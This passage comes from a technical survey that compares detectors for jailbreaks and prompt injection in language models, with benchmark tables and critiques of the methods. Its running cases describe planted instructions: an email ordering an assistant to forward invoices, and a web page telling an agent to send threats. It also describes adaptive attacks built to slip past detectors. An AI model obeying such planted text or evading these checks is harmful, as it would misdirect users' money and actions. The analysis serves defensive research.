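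The researchers instead built Attention Sharpening, which changes how the model processes every prompt, without flagging any. It divides the attention scores by a temperature below 1, so that large weights grow and small ones shrink. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each weight and rescaling the results to keep the total the same. If the request has 70% of the attention and the jailbreak text 30%, their shares become about 84% and 16%.

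If the jailbreak text has the larger share of the attention, sharpening moves even more attention away from the request. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model may then lose track of the harmful aim and reply harmlessly. The same shift could also make the model ignore part of an ordinary request.

In the paper's test on four recent models, 51% of the jailbreaks still succeeded on average with Attention Sharpening, and the average win rate was 80.7%. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures, with 48% and 82.9%, but Attention Sharpening has the advantage of adding no queries or memory. SmoothLLM cut the success rate to 29% but lowered the win rate to 66.1%.

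### Having the model grade the prompt

SelfGrader uses a language model, by default the one being protected, to grade the prompt for harm on a numerical scale. It calculates the harm score from the probabilities of the possible grades rather than from the single grade the model writes. If a grade of 8 has a probability of 70% and a grade of 6 has 30%, the harm score is 7.4.

The program then requests a second grade for how harmless the prompt is, and combines the two:

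s = ½ · s_harm + ½ · (Q − 1 − s_harmless)

where Q is the number of possible grades. On a scale from 0 to 9, a harm score of 7.4 and a harmlessness score of 2 give (7.4 + 7)/2 = 7.2, above the default threshold of 4.5.

*SelfGrader* reports that adding the second grade to the harm grade lowers the false positive rate on Llama-3-8B from 29.3% to 1.9%. Removing the graded examples from the method's instructions raised the share of attacks that passed from 2.5% to 70.3%.

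SelfGrader measures how harmful the model rates a request, not how likely the model is to refuse it, so it can flag a harmful request that the model answers every time. But a weak model can rate requests inaccurately. On Vicuna-13B, 55% of a set of hand-written jailbreaks got past SelfGrader.

### Later tests of Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter

*SelfGrader* also contains the most extensive later test of both methods, though its researchers had an interest in showing that their own detector was better. The test used four models and six sets of attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, ActorAttack, 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks, 315 harmful requests in Bengali, and prompts from DrAttack, which breaks a request into less obvious parts. Harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, school mathematics problems, coding tasks and OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

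The researchers report the share of attacks that pass the detector separately from the attack success rate, as Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. Subtracting the share that passes from 100% gives a TPR that excludes the model's own refusals, which the TPRs in *Gradient Cuff* include.

| On Llama-3-8B | TPR | FPR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
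| No defence | – | – | 10.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 6.3% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| GradSafe | 37.2% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 30.0% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| Gradient Cuff | 92.3% | 25.2% | 2.4% |
| Token Highlighter | 92.5% | 99.2% | 3.3% |
| SelfGrader | 97.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Gradient Cuff prevents three quarters of the successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, but it also rejects a quarter of the harmless prompts. The false alarm rate ranges from 10% on OR-Bench to 51% on the coding tasks. The original evaluation would not have revealed this because it used harmless chat prompts. A coding assistant would need a threshold set using coding requests.

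The results also vary greatly between models. The next table shows Gradient Cuff's results on all four models, along with the attack success rate against Token Highlighter. The figures for attacks on Vicuna-13B exclude the hand-written jailbreaks, on which Gradient Cuff ran out of memory.

| Model | ASR without a defence | Gradient Cuff: TPR | Gradient Cuff: FPR | Gradient Cuff: ASR | Token Highlighter: ASR |
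|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 92.3% | 25.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9% | 49.8% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 56.4% | 68.0% | 11.1% | 17.1% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Gradient Cuff's performance is hard to compare across models because its false positive rates vary. On Qwen2.5-7B, a lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, so 49.8% may be far from its best result. The fixed threshold in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* causes a similar problem, although the paper describes its settings for rival defences as the recommended ones.

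Gradient Cuff also did poorly against AutoDAN on Vicuna-13B, where 78% of the prompts passed, as it had on the smaller Vicuna. On Qwen2.5-7B, 88% of the Bengali requests passed, possibly because the model refused in Bengali and the list of refusal phrases is in English. Only 16% passed on Llama-3-8B, which may have replied in English more often.

Gradient Cuff did better against three attacks that rewrite their prompts using feedback from the model and the detector. On Llama-3-8B, these attacks succeeded 51.3% of the time without a defence, 2.0% with Gradient Cuff and 2.7% with SelfGrader. This is a strong result from a competing paper's test, but Gradient Cuff also rejected a quarter of harmless prompts, and such a high rejection rate makes it easier to stop attacks.

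Gradient Cuff was even slower on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama-3-8B. It took about 81 seconds per prompt, where a normal reply took 5.

Token Highlighter's false positive rates of about 99% on all four models, by contrast, are not credible as a measure of refusals. In *Attention Slipping*, Llama-3.1-8B with Token Highlighter had a win rate of 84.6% on the same 805 AlpacaEval instructions, which would be impossible if it had refused nearly all of them. The method has no rule for blocking prompts, and *SelfGrader* may have counted every altered prompt as blocked, but that would not explain why all the attacks on Qwen3.5-9B passed.

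Some of these rates are also arithmetically impossible. On Qwen3.5-9B, the reported rate for the 164 coding tasks is 99.96%, but a single error would lower it to 99.39%. Even averaging four runs could not give 99.96%. Token Highlighter's attack success rates are more useful because they depend on the replies. They suggest that it prevents about two thirds of successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and four fifths on Qwen2.5-7B.

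The researchers say they made the GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack prompts separately for each model, but the tests on all three models probably used the same prompts. Prompt Guard, a small classifier whose output doesn't depend on the protected model, let through 8% of the GCG prompts, 42% of the AutoDAN prompts and 94% of the DrAttack prompts on Llama-3-8B, and exactly the same shares on both Qwen models. If the prompts were the same, many were designed for a different model, which could make the Qwen models look safer than they are.

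### Models that reason before they reply

On Qwen3.5-9B, Gradient Cuff flagged none of more than 4,300 harmful and harmless prompts, yet only about one attack in a thousand drew a harmful reply. If the model had refused the other attacks in the usual words, Gradient Cuff's sampling step would have rejected nearly all of them, because it rejects a prompt when at least six in ten sampled replies are refusals.

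The detector must therefore have failed to recognise the model's safe replies as refusals. *SelfGrader* does not explain why. The model may have declined in words that were not on the list, the program may have cut off its replies too early, or the code may have had a bug.

Reasoning could have produced exactly the failure seen on Qwen3.5-9B, but the test doesn't establish whether it did. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before the reply that the user sees. If a program samples only the first part of the output, it will find reasoning and no refusal. The refusal loss then stays at 1 for every prompt and every shift, so the gradient norm is zero.

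Reasoning text can also cause false alarms. A model planning a harmless answer may write "I can't tell which version the user has", which contains one of Gradient Cuff's refusal phrases. The program should therefore search only the final reply. This fixes the error but requires much more computation, since 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 110 samples adds up to 110,000 tokens for a single prompt.

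The problem for Token Highlighter is deeper. It computes the probability of a fixed agreeing sentence directly after the prompt, where a reasoning model would normally begin to reason. If r stands for a chain of reasoning, the probability that the model eventually agrees is

P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

A program can't add up all possible reasoning chains. It could sample one chain, r, and compute the gradient of P(y | x, r), but that would leave out how the prompt affects the reasoning. For example, a role-play template might work mainly by leading the model to reason that the request is fiction. With that reasoning fixed, the template may seem to have little influence on the reply.

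Single-pass detection would also need changes for reasoning models, because the first five tokens of their output may be a routine opening such as "The user is asking", whatever the prompt. A developer could use the first tokens of the final reply instead, but the model has usually settled on an answer by then, so there may be little uncertainty to detect.

### Partial and safe answers

Changes in safety training affect the refusal signal even without reasoning. In August 2025, OpenAI described safe-completions, a method it used to train GPT-5. Earlier training mainly taught models to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. Safe-completions instead rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. The model can still refuse, but it may also give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

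Suppose a user asks how to ignite a firework composition, and the model explains the general safety rules without giving a formula. Gradient Cuff would count this reply as compliance if it contains no refusal phrase. If a jailbreak made the model give the formula too, Gradient Cuff would also count that reply as compliance. Even if a small shift of the embeddings restored the safe answer, the refusal loss f would stay at 1 and its gradient norm at zero.

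A helpful reply can just as easily be mistaken for a refusal. One that begins "I can't give exact quantities, but here is how the process works" counts as a refusal even if it fully answers a student's question. Gradient Cuff could then reject a prompt that the model had already handled safely and usefully.

A developer could replace the list of phrases with a judge that classifies each reply as harmful or safe, and define f as the share of harmful replies. f would still change steeply around a jailbreak that depends on fragile wording, because small shifts in the prompt would turn harmful replies into safe ones. This would preserve the idea behind Gradient Cuff, but it would take more computation, and the judge's errors would add noise to the gradient.

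The sentence Token Highlighter uses, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", could introduce a safe partial answer as naturally as a harmful one, so its probability would be weaker evidence of which kind of answer follows. Soft removal might still weaken the jailbreak and restore the safe answer, but the influence scores would be a less reliable guide to which tokens to weaken.

These effects follow from how the methods work, but their size on any particular model has to be tested. An operator can investigate this with little effort before installing either method by sampling replies to a few hundred harmful and harmless requests and checking by hand whether the refusal phrases separate safe replies from harmful ones.

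## Detecting instructions hidden in data

In case B, an email contains an instruction for an assistant to forward invoices. Nothing in that instruction would trigger a refusal, so the model's refusal loss stays near 1 however the program shifts the prompt, and a longer list of refusal phrases would not help. To catch this attack, a detector has to check whether something in the data is steering the model.

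Most such detectors need the application to separate the data from the instructions. Some then read only the data, while others also need the exact position of the user's request in the prompt.

### Known-answer detection

Yohei Nakajima proposed known-answer detection in a 2022 Twitter post. A program prompts a language model, here called the detection model, to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows, then appends the data to this prompt. The program treats the data as clean if the reply contains the word. If the word is missing, the detection model probably followed an instruction in the data instead.

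Suppose the secret word is "kestrel". The table gives four possible outcomes.

| Data | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An email that suggests lunch on Tuesday | "kestrel" | Clean data passes |
| The same email with a planted order to forward invoices | "I have forwarded the invoices" | Attack caught |
| The same email with a planted order to forward invoices | "kestrel" | Attack missed |
| An email that asks the reader to confirm lunch | "Yes, Tuesday works" | False alarm |

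In the third row, the attack got through because the detection model followed its instructions exactly. The method therefore works best with a model that is easily distracted. The fourth row shows the opposite problem, which could also affect the recipe in case D, since any legitimate instruction may distract the model.

The application has to remove the user's request before the test. Otherwise the detection model might carry out the request instead of repeating the word, and harmless prompts would look like attacks.

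Results depend heavily on the detection model. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested the method with five small open-weight models, using the probability of the secret word as the score. One benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, inserts one language task, such as spam detection, into the data for another. The AUROC on it was 0.99 with Mistral-7B but 0.27 with Gemma-2-9B. A value so far below 0.5 means the secret word was usually more likely after an attack than after clean data. On a set of short prompts published by the company deepset, the five models averaged only 0.57.

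A model that resists injections well can be very bad at detecting them. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign to ignore planted instructions. Known-answer detection with these models raised no false alarms, but it missed 99% and 95% of attacks designed to evade it. About one in twenty of the missed attacks still succeeded against the same model when it performed the user's task. A model may ignore a planted sentence when its detection task is to repeat a word, but obey that sentence when the user's task is to classify a post.

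### DataSentinel and the game against an attacker

DataSentinel keeps the secret word but fine-tunes the detection model to be easier to hijack. Let g be the detection model, s the instruction to repeat the secret word k, and ℓ the negative log-probability that g replies with k. For clean data x and contaminated data x′, training minimises

−ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) + β · ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x))

where ‖ means joining two texts and β, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how much weight clean data gets. The expression falls when the word becomes less likely after an attack or more likely after clean data. Suppose the model repeats the word 90% of the time after clean data and 20% of the time after an attack. The losses are 0.11 and 1.61, so the expression equals −1.50. If training changes the two probabilities to 99% and 1%, it falls to about −4.60.

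The contaminated data comes from a simulated attacker. In each round, a program searches for text that gets past the current detection model but still makes the protected model perform a planted task. The detection model then trains on the results before the next round. Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with 500 news-summary tasks in about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about 90 cents to rent for that time.

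Liu and colleagues tested the detector on seven language tasks, using each as the user's task and as the planted task, which gives 49 pairings. Across nine published attacks and 35,700 contaminated texts, they report false positive rates of at most 1% and miss rates of at most 7%, although their detailed tables show no miss rate above 2%. Ordinary known-answer detection had false positive rates of 1% to 10% on the same tasks and missed up to 21% of cases of one optimised attack.

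In a harder test, an adaptive attacker knew both models and the detection instruction, but not the secret word. The planted task was always sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative).

| User's task | Known-answer detection: missed | DataSentinel: missed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 18% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 3% |
| Hate detection | 34% | 6% |
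| Natural language inference | 27% | 0% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 4% |
| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 87% |

DataSentinel can fail when the user's task and the attacker's task are both sentiment analysis. If an application asks whether a film review is positive, an attacker can change the answer by changing the review, without planting any instruction. The detection model then has no injected instruction to follow, so it repeats the secret word and the attack goes undetected. DataSentinel caught all or nearly all of the published attacks on this pair of tasks, which did contain instructions.

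Liu and colleagues tested only this one matching pair against the adaptive attack, but the explanation should apply more widely. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email, a thief only needs to change the account number. This changes what the agent does without adding an instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions would have nothing to flag.

DataSentinel adds one short query per text. In the tests, this query took 1.6 seconds, while the protected model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. A detection model with only one billion parameters took 0.7 seconds and performed almost as well, with an average miss rate of 1%.

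The programme committee that accepted the paper for a 2025 security conference was also concerned that, as models get better at following instructions, an attacker might get the detection model to both repeat the secret word and follow the planted instruction. Fine-tuning held up against the attacks in the paper, but none of the paper's detection models had more than eight billion parameters.

### Attention Tracker

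Attention Tracker measures how much of the protected model's attention goes to the user's instruction. A model computes attention separately in many units called heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens read so far. Just before the model writes its reply, some heads normally put much of their weight on the user's instruction. Hung and colleagues found that a planted instruction draws weight away from the user's instruction, which they call the distraction effect.

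Let A(I) be the weight that a head puts on the user's instruction and A(D) the weight it puts on the data, measured from the last token of the prompt. The focus score of the head is

FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) points out that this is the version in the researchers' code. The original paper uses A(I) alone. The detector averages the focus scores of selected heads and flags the data if the average is below a threshold t.

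To select the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, which served as clean data for an instruction to say a random word. They made attacks by adding a simple order to each sentence. The program keeps a head if

μ_clean − k · s_clean > μ_attack + k · s_attack

where μ is the mean score of the head, s is its standard deviation, and k is 4. The table applies this rule to three heads with invented values.

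| Head | Clean: mean, deviation | Attack: mean, deviation | Left side | Right side | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.65, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | No |

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email. Head 1 puts a weight of 0.12 on the request and 0.28 on the email, and the rest on other tokens, such as the markers that separate messages. Its focus score is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28) = 0.30. Head 2 has weights of 0.10 and 0.30, for a score of 0.25. The average is 0.275, so a detector with t = 0.5 flags the email. If the weights were 0.28 and 0.12 for head 1 and 0.24 and 0.16 for head 2, the average would be 0.65 and the email would pass.

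The selection rule keeps only about 0.3% of the heads on Llama-3-8B, or three out of 1,024. With all heads, the AUROC on the deepset prompts is 0.82. It rises to 0.99 at k = 4 and drops to 0.87 at k = 5, where only about one head is left. Since k = 4 gave the best result on this test set, the headline figures may be partly due to that choice.

Hung and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset. They give no value for the threshold t, so an operator has to find one and measure the false alarms. The deepset prompts come without a user instruction, so they added a dummy one telling the model to say a meaningless string. The test therefore measured how much the prompts distracted the model from an artificial instruction. Replacing the dummy instruction with other dummy texts gave AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97 on the smallest model.

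The score depends on where the program places the boundary between instruction and data. If it counts a few tokens of the email as part of the request, it adds their weight to the wrong total. Kawasaki and Lee found an error of this kind in the original code, which inserted the start-of-text marker twice on some models and so shifted every later token by one position. Their corrected version still had an average AUROC of 0.97 on deepset, so the error seems to have done little harm there.

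Hung and colleagues call the overhead negligible because the model computes attention anyway, but the detector also has to store the attention weights. Kawasaki and Lee measured a rise in peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. The space needed for the weights grows with the square of the input length, so a tool result four times as long would need about 16 times as much. The detector uses only the weights from the last token, so a program that kept just those could avoid most of the increase, but Kawasaki and Lee did not build one.

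### Changes in activations and actions

Another way to detect an injection is to compare the protected model before and after it reads the data. Abdelnabi and colleagues do this with activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, describe the procedure. A program runs the model on the user's request and records the activations at the last token. It then runs the model on the request together with the data, records them again, and subtracts the first set from the second:

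Δ = a(request ‖ data) − a(request)

A classifier learns from examples which differences indicate that the model has drifted to another task. The program must separate the request from the data so that the first prompt contains only the request. Because the classifier's only input is the difference, its output should depend less on what the user asked for and more on the effect of the data.

PIShield also classifies activations, but without the subtraction. Kawasaki and Lee describe it as a linear classifier applied to the final token's activations from particular layers. This method does not require a marked boundary, so the classifier has to learn from its training examples how planted instructions affect the activations and which instructions belong in a prompt.

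MELON compares actions instead. Before an agent uses a tool, MELON reruns the step with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the data must have prompted the call, and MELON flags it. In case B, the assistant would try to forward the invoices even without the request for a summary. A call that the user wanted should not appear in the second run, where the request is masked.

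MELON uses the boundary to determine what to mask, and its second run doubles the computation for each step. According to Kawasaki and Lee, the method has provable guarantees under certain conditions. However, its rule appears to have two gaps. If planted text makes an assistant write a false summary, there is no tool call to compare. If a user tells a coding agent to install a program according to its manual, the manual alone may lead the agent to run the same command, causing a false alarm.

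### AlignSentinel and harmless instructions

Case D, the recipe full of commands, is a problem for any detector that treats every instruction in data as an attack. The AlignSentinel classifier sorts text into three classes by how it relates to a higher-priority instruction. It compares a tool result with the user's request, and a user's prompt with the developer's system prompt.

| Class | Meaning | Example when a user asks for shoe coupons |
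|---|---|---|
| Misaligned instruction | Tries to override the task | A tool result that asks for help with a resale scam |
| Aligned instruction | Fits or supports the task | A list of coupons with advice to apply them at checkout |
| Non-instruction | Neither supports nor contradicts the task | The list of coupons alone |

AlignSentinel counts an instruction in the data as an attack only if it does not fit the user's request. If a user asks how long a cake needs in the oven, AlignSentinel should let the recipe's commands through but flag a planted order to forward invoices.

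AlignSentinel uses the attention from every token of the data to every token of the request. A 12-token request and a 40-token tool result form 480 pairs of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, each pair has 1,024 attention values, one for each head. The simpler version, Avg-first, averages these 480 lists and gives the result to a small neural network. Enc-first passes each list through part of the network before averaging, which preserves more detail. Both versions need the exact positions of the request and the data in the prompt.

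Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a new benchmark because existing ones contain almost no harmless instructions. It covers eight fields, such as coding and shopping, with ten agents in each. They trained the detector on eight agents per field and tested it on the other two. The next table averages their results on Qwen3-8B over the eight fields and includes a text classifier designed by Chen and colleagues, which reads the data without the user's request.

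| Detector | Tool results: FPR | Tool results: missed | User prompts: FPR | User prompts: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 13.6% | 16.0% | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| Attention Tracker | 8.6% | 14.5% | 0.6% | 80.0% |
| Task drift | 19.9% | 24.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Text classifier | 0.6% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| AlignSentinel, Enc-first | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

DataSentinel does no better than chance on user prompts, which is expected because nearly every user prompt is an instruction and can distract the detection model. On tool results, its false positive rate was 48% in entertainment and 46% in language, but at most 6% in the other six fields. Half of the harmless tool results contained instructions, so flagging every instruction would produce about the same rates as the two high ones.

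The comparison gives AlignSentinel an advantage over DataSentinel, which had never trained on aligned instructions. DataSentinel's training code was not available, so Jia and colleagues used the released version. The text classifier and the task-drift method trained on the same examples as AlignSentinel.

The text classifier's results also show that the tool-result test is fairly easy. The classifier isn't given the user's request, yet it misses only 4.9% of attacks and raises almost no false alarms, so wording alone must be enough to tell most of the planted instructions from the harmless ones. GPT-4o wrote both kinds, and some attacks consist only of the planted instruction, with no real tool output around it. The text classifier does much worse on user prompts, so that test is better evidence that AlignSentinel compares two instructions.

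(For the same model, the paper's summary table gives slightly higher error rates on tool results, with an FPR of 1% and a miss rate of 2%. The difference does not affect the ranking.)

AlignSentinel also did fairly well on data from other sources. Jia and colleagues tested it on 100 examples from Open-Prompt-Injection with three protected models. Enc-first had false positive rates of 0% to 6% and missed at most 5% of attacks. Avg-first missed no attacks, but its false positive rate reached 15% on Llama-3.1-8B.

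In an adaptive attack on the same benchmark, the miss rate rose from zero to between 5% and 8%. The attack's success rate against the protected models fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. The false positive rates in this test match those of Avg-first, so the better version was probably not tested against the attack. The attacker's search was also short, at 50 steps per example.

Some honest text is still hard to place in the three classes. A real supplier's request to send invoices to a new address does not support the task of summarising the email, but it doesn't try to override the task either, because the supplier is writing to a person. The email therefore seems to belong in the third class, but it may look just like the attack in case B. An attacker can also write instructions that fit the task. When a user asks for the best coupon, a planted recommendation for a fraudulent shop may look aligned.

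### A test on agents' tool results

The tool results in the AlignSentinel examples are one or two sentences long, but real agents read bank records, message histories and whole web pages. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on three agent benchmarks as well as on the short deepset prompts.

- AgentDojo places injections in realistic data that an agent retrieves through tools over several steps. Kawasaki and Lee used the banking and Slack tasks, 51 samples in all, because the others needed too much memory.
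- InjecAgent covers agents with 17 kinds of tool. The test used 16 of them, with 992 attacks and 16 harmless samples.
- LLMail-Inject comes from a competition in attacking a simulated email assistant. It contains only attacks, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove the injections from 272 emails to make harmless versions.

They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues, ranging from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In AgentDojo, they treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data.

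They also introduced AttnDA, which uses the same focus scores but replaces the average over a few heads with a weighted sum over all of them. The weight of each head is approximately

w = (μ_attack − μ_clean) / (v_clean + v_attack)

where v is the variance of the focus score. (The full formula adds a small constant that keeps the weights stable.) A head gets a large weight if attacks change its focus score a lot and the score otherwise varies little. The weight is negative if attacks lower the score and positive if they raise it, so a higher total always points to an attack.

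Suppose the score of head A falls from 0.70 to 0.40 under attack, and its variances add up to 0.02. Its weight is −0.30/0.02 = −15. The score of head B rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and its variances add up to 0.01, so its weight is +15. A typical clean text then has a total of −15 × 0.70 + 15 × 0.30 = −6.0, and a typical attack has −15 × 0.40 + 15 × 0.45 = 0.75. A plain average of the two focus scores would change only from 0.50 to 0.425, because the two changes partly cancel. Attention Tracker would discard head B, since it keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction drops under attack.

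Kawasaki and Lee first trained both detectors on the artificial sentences from the original paper and then on a separate part of each test's dataset. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five models.

| Test | Attention Tracker, artificial training data | AttnDA, artificial training data | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
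| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Attention Tracker is barely better than guessing on AgentDojo, and training on AgentDojo hardly helps. This is strong evidence against Hung and colleagues' claim that the selected heads work on any dataset. Training on similar data does largely solve the problem on InjecAgent. Attention Tracker still outperforms AttnDA on deepset and LLMail-Inject in both conditions.

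Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure on AgentDojo to long, structured tool results. On Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of attacks and harmless samples largely overlapped for AgentDojo but were clearly separate for deepset. But AgentDojo inputs differ from deepset prompts in content and structure as well as length. Hung and colleagues had found that varying the length of the data under a fixed instruction had only a small effect on the focus score. The structure of the tool results may therefore matter more than their length, but neither paper separates the two effects.

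### Heads that react the other way

AttnDA's learned weights help explain why Attention Tracker fails. On Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended more, rather than less, to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo sample contained an attack. These heads accounted for 27.1% of the total squared weight. On the other datasets, such heads accounted for at most 3.6%, and for practically none on LLMail-Inject.

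Reversed heads are probably only part of the explanation, because nearly three quarters of the squared weight is on heads that behave as Attention Tracker assumes. In another experiment on the same model, Kawasaki and Lee removed the division by the variances, so that each head's weight was the difference between its two means. This version's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the full AttnDA and 0.44 for Attention Tracker. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from using all the heads, each weighted with the right sign and in proportion to how strongly it reacts.

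Kawasaki and Lee also used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the weights learned on different datasets. The AgentDojo weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with the others. When they resampled the AgentDojo training data and fitted the weights again, the similarity was 0.80, so chance alone does not explain the low values. Still, about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign across resamples, and they rightly decline to interpret individual heads.

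### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Operators rarely have examples of the attacks they will face, so Kawasaki and Lee trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other three. They also included an activation classifier, which applies logistic regression to the last layer's activations at the final token.

| Detector | Average AUROC on a different dataset | AUROC on AgentDojo after training elsewhere |
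|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| AttnDA | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.65 |
| Activation classifier | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.59 |

The activation classifier reached 0.87 to 0.99 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but what it learned did not carry over to other datasets. Kawasaki and Lee suggest two reasons. Activations contain many more numbers than there are attention heads, which makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data. They also reveal more about individual words, while attention mostly reflects how the model weights different parts of the input.

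This result casts doubt on activation classifiers in general, but it does not directly test task-drift detection or PIShield. Unlike Abdelnabi and colleagues' method, the classifier did not subtract the activations for the user's request. It also used only the last layer, whereas PIShield uses selected layers. Subtracting those activations or using selected layers could improve transfer.

More complex versions of AttnDA also transferred badly. One version modelled how each pair of heads varies together. Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, so this version had to estimate a covariance matrix with about 113,000 entries from fewer than 51 samples. Its AUROC was 0.92 on AgentDojo but only 0.41 on InjecAgent, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for ordinary AttnDA.

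The study's main weakness is its small number of AgentDojo samples. It had only 51, and some of those were used for training, which left fewer for testing. AttnDA scored 0.94, and the 95% interval that Kawasaki and Lee estimate for it, 0.84 to 1.00, is clearly above Attention Tracker's 0.62. However, the interval accounts only for the choice of test samples, and a different training set could also change the result. For AttnDA trained on AgentDojo and tested on the other datasets, the intervals include Attention Tracker's averages, so AttnDA's advantage there is uncertain.

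The other datasets have problems too. InjecAgent's AUROCs were calculated from at most 16 harmless samples. The harmless emails in LLMail-Inject are attacks with a piece cut out, and some may be only fragments, so a detector could partly be telling cut emails from intact ones. Kawasaki and Lee warn against treating this set as realistic.

All five models were small and came out by 2024, so the reversed heads may differ in the models that companies now use for agents. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, sponsored the research, and Kawasaki gives a HiddenLayer address. The paper also promotes its own detector, AttnDA, over a rival. But it reports the tests where AttnDA loses, and Attention Tracker's poor result on AgentDojo does not depend on how well AttnDA works.

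Kawasaki and Lee advise anyone who uses an attention-based detector with agents to include agent data in its training. An operator would need to collect tool results from the actual system and plant test injections in them. The best reason to do this is that the detector scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when its training included agent data. It scored only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data, which suggests that a ready-made version might achieve little.

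## What each kind of detector does with the other attack

An email assistant faces jailbreaks from its users and injections from anyone who emails them, so its developer would like one detector that stops both. Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff only on jailbreaks, and a search found no later tests of Gradient Cuff or Token Highlighter on an injection benchmark. The predictions for both detectors in cases B, C and D are therefore inferred from their formulas, with support from tests of similar methods.

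### Gradient Cuff on an email, a web page and a recipe

In case B, the user asks for a summary of an email that also contains an order to forward invoices. The model may obey the order, ignore it, or summarize the email and mention the suspicious request. None of these replies needs a refusal phrase, so Gradient Cuff would normally count all of them as compliance.

Suppose the model obeys the planted order in 70% of its replies and ignores it in the rest, and small shifts of the embeddings cut obedience to 10%. This attack is fragile, which is the property Gradient Cuff uses to detect jailbreaks. But the refusal loss is 1 before and after every shift, so the differences and the gradient norm are all zero, and the email passes at any threshold.

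The list of refusal phrases could even make the detector reject the wrong emails. A model that resists the attack may write "I cannot follow the instruction in this email, but here is the summary", which counts as a refusal. A model that follows the injected instruction would not normally include such a phrase. If most resisting replies took this form, the sampling step would reject emails whose attacks failed and pass those whose attacks worked.

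Case C is more favourable for this detector, because the web page tells the agent to send threats, which the model should refuse to do for anyone. The sampling step catches the attack if the model mostly refuses, and the gradient step can catch it if a disguise makes the model obey but small shifts bring the refusals back. However, an agent that notices the instruction may ignore it and keep comparing hotel prices. The refusal loss then stays at 1, as in case B, because the model hasn't refused anything.

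Even when a jailbreak detector correctly rejects the input in case C, the fixed refusal goes to a user who only wanted a hotel, rather than to the attacker as it would in a jailbreak, and the page's author has still disrupted the task. An injection detector that checks the page separately could drop it and let the agent continue with the other pages.

Gradient Cuff should pass the recipe in case D, since a model has no reason to refuse to give a baking time. It gets the recipe right and the invoices wrong because the model readily answers both prompts.

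The amount of computation also grows with the amount of data. For a 4,000-token document, 110 queries require processing 440,000 tokens of input, unless the software can reuse some of the computation. Checking ten tool results for an agent would take up to 1,100 sampled replies, and the program would have to prevent those replies from calling any tools.

### Token Highlighter on a long document

With α = 0.25 and β = 0.3, Token Highlighter selects 1,000 tokens of a 4,000-token document and shrinks their embeddings to 30% of their original length. If the injected instruction has 20 tokens, at least 980 of the selected tokens, or 98%, belong to legitimate text. In a short jailbreak prompt, the attack may make up most of the tokens, so a smaller share of the weakened tokens is likely to be legitimate.

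An operator could lower α to 0.005, which would select exactly 20 tokens. But nobody knows the length of a planted order in advance, and a small α helps only if the order's tokens rank highest. There is little reason to expect that, because the ranking depends on how much each token affects how likely the model is to reply, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."

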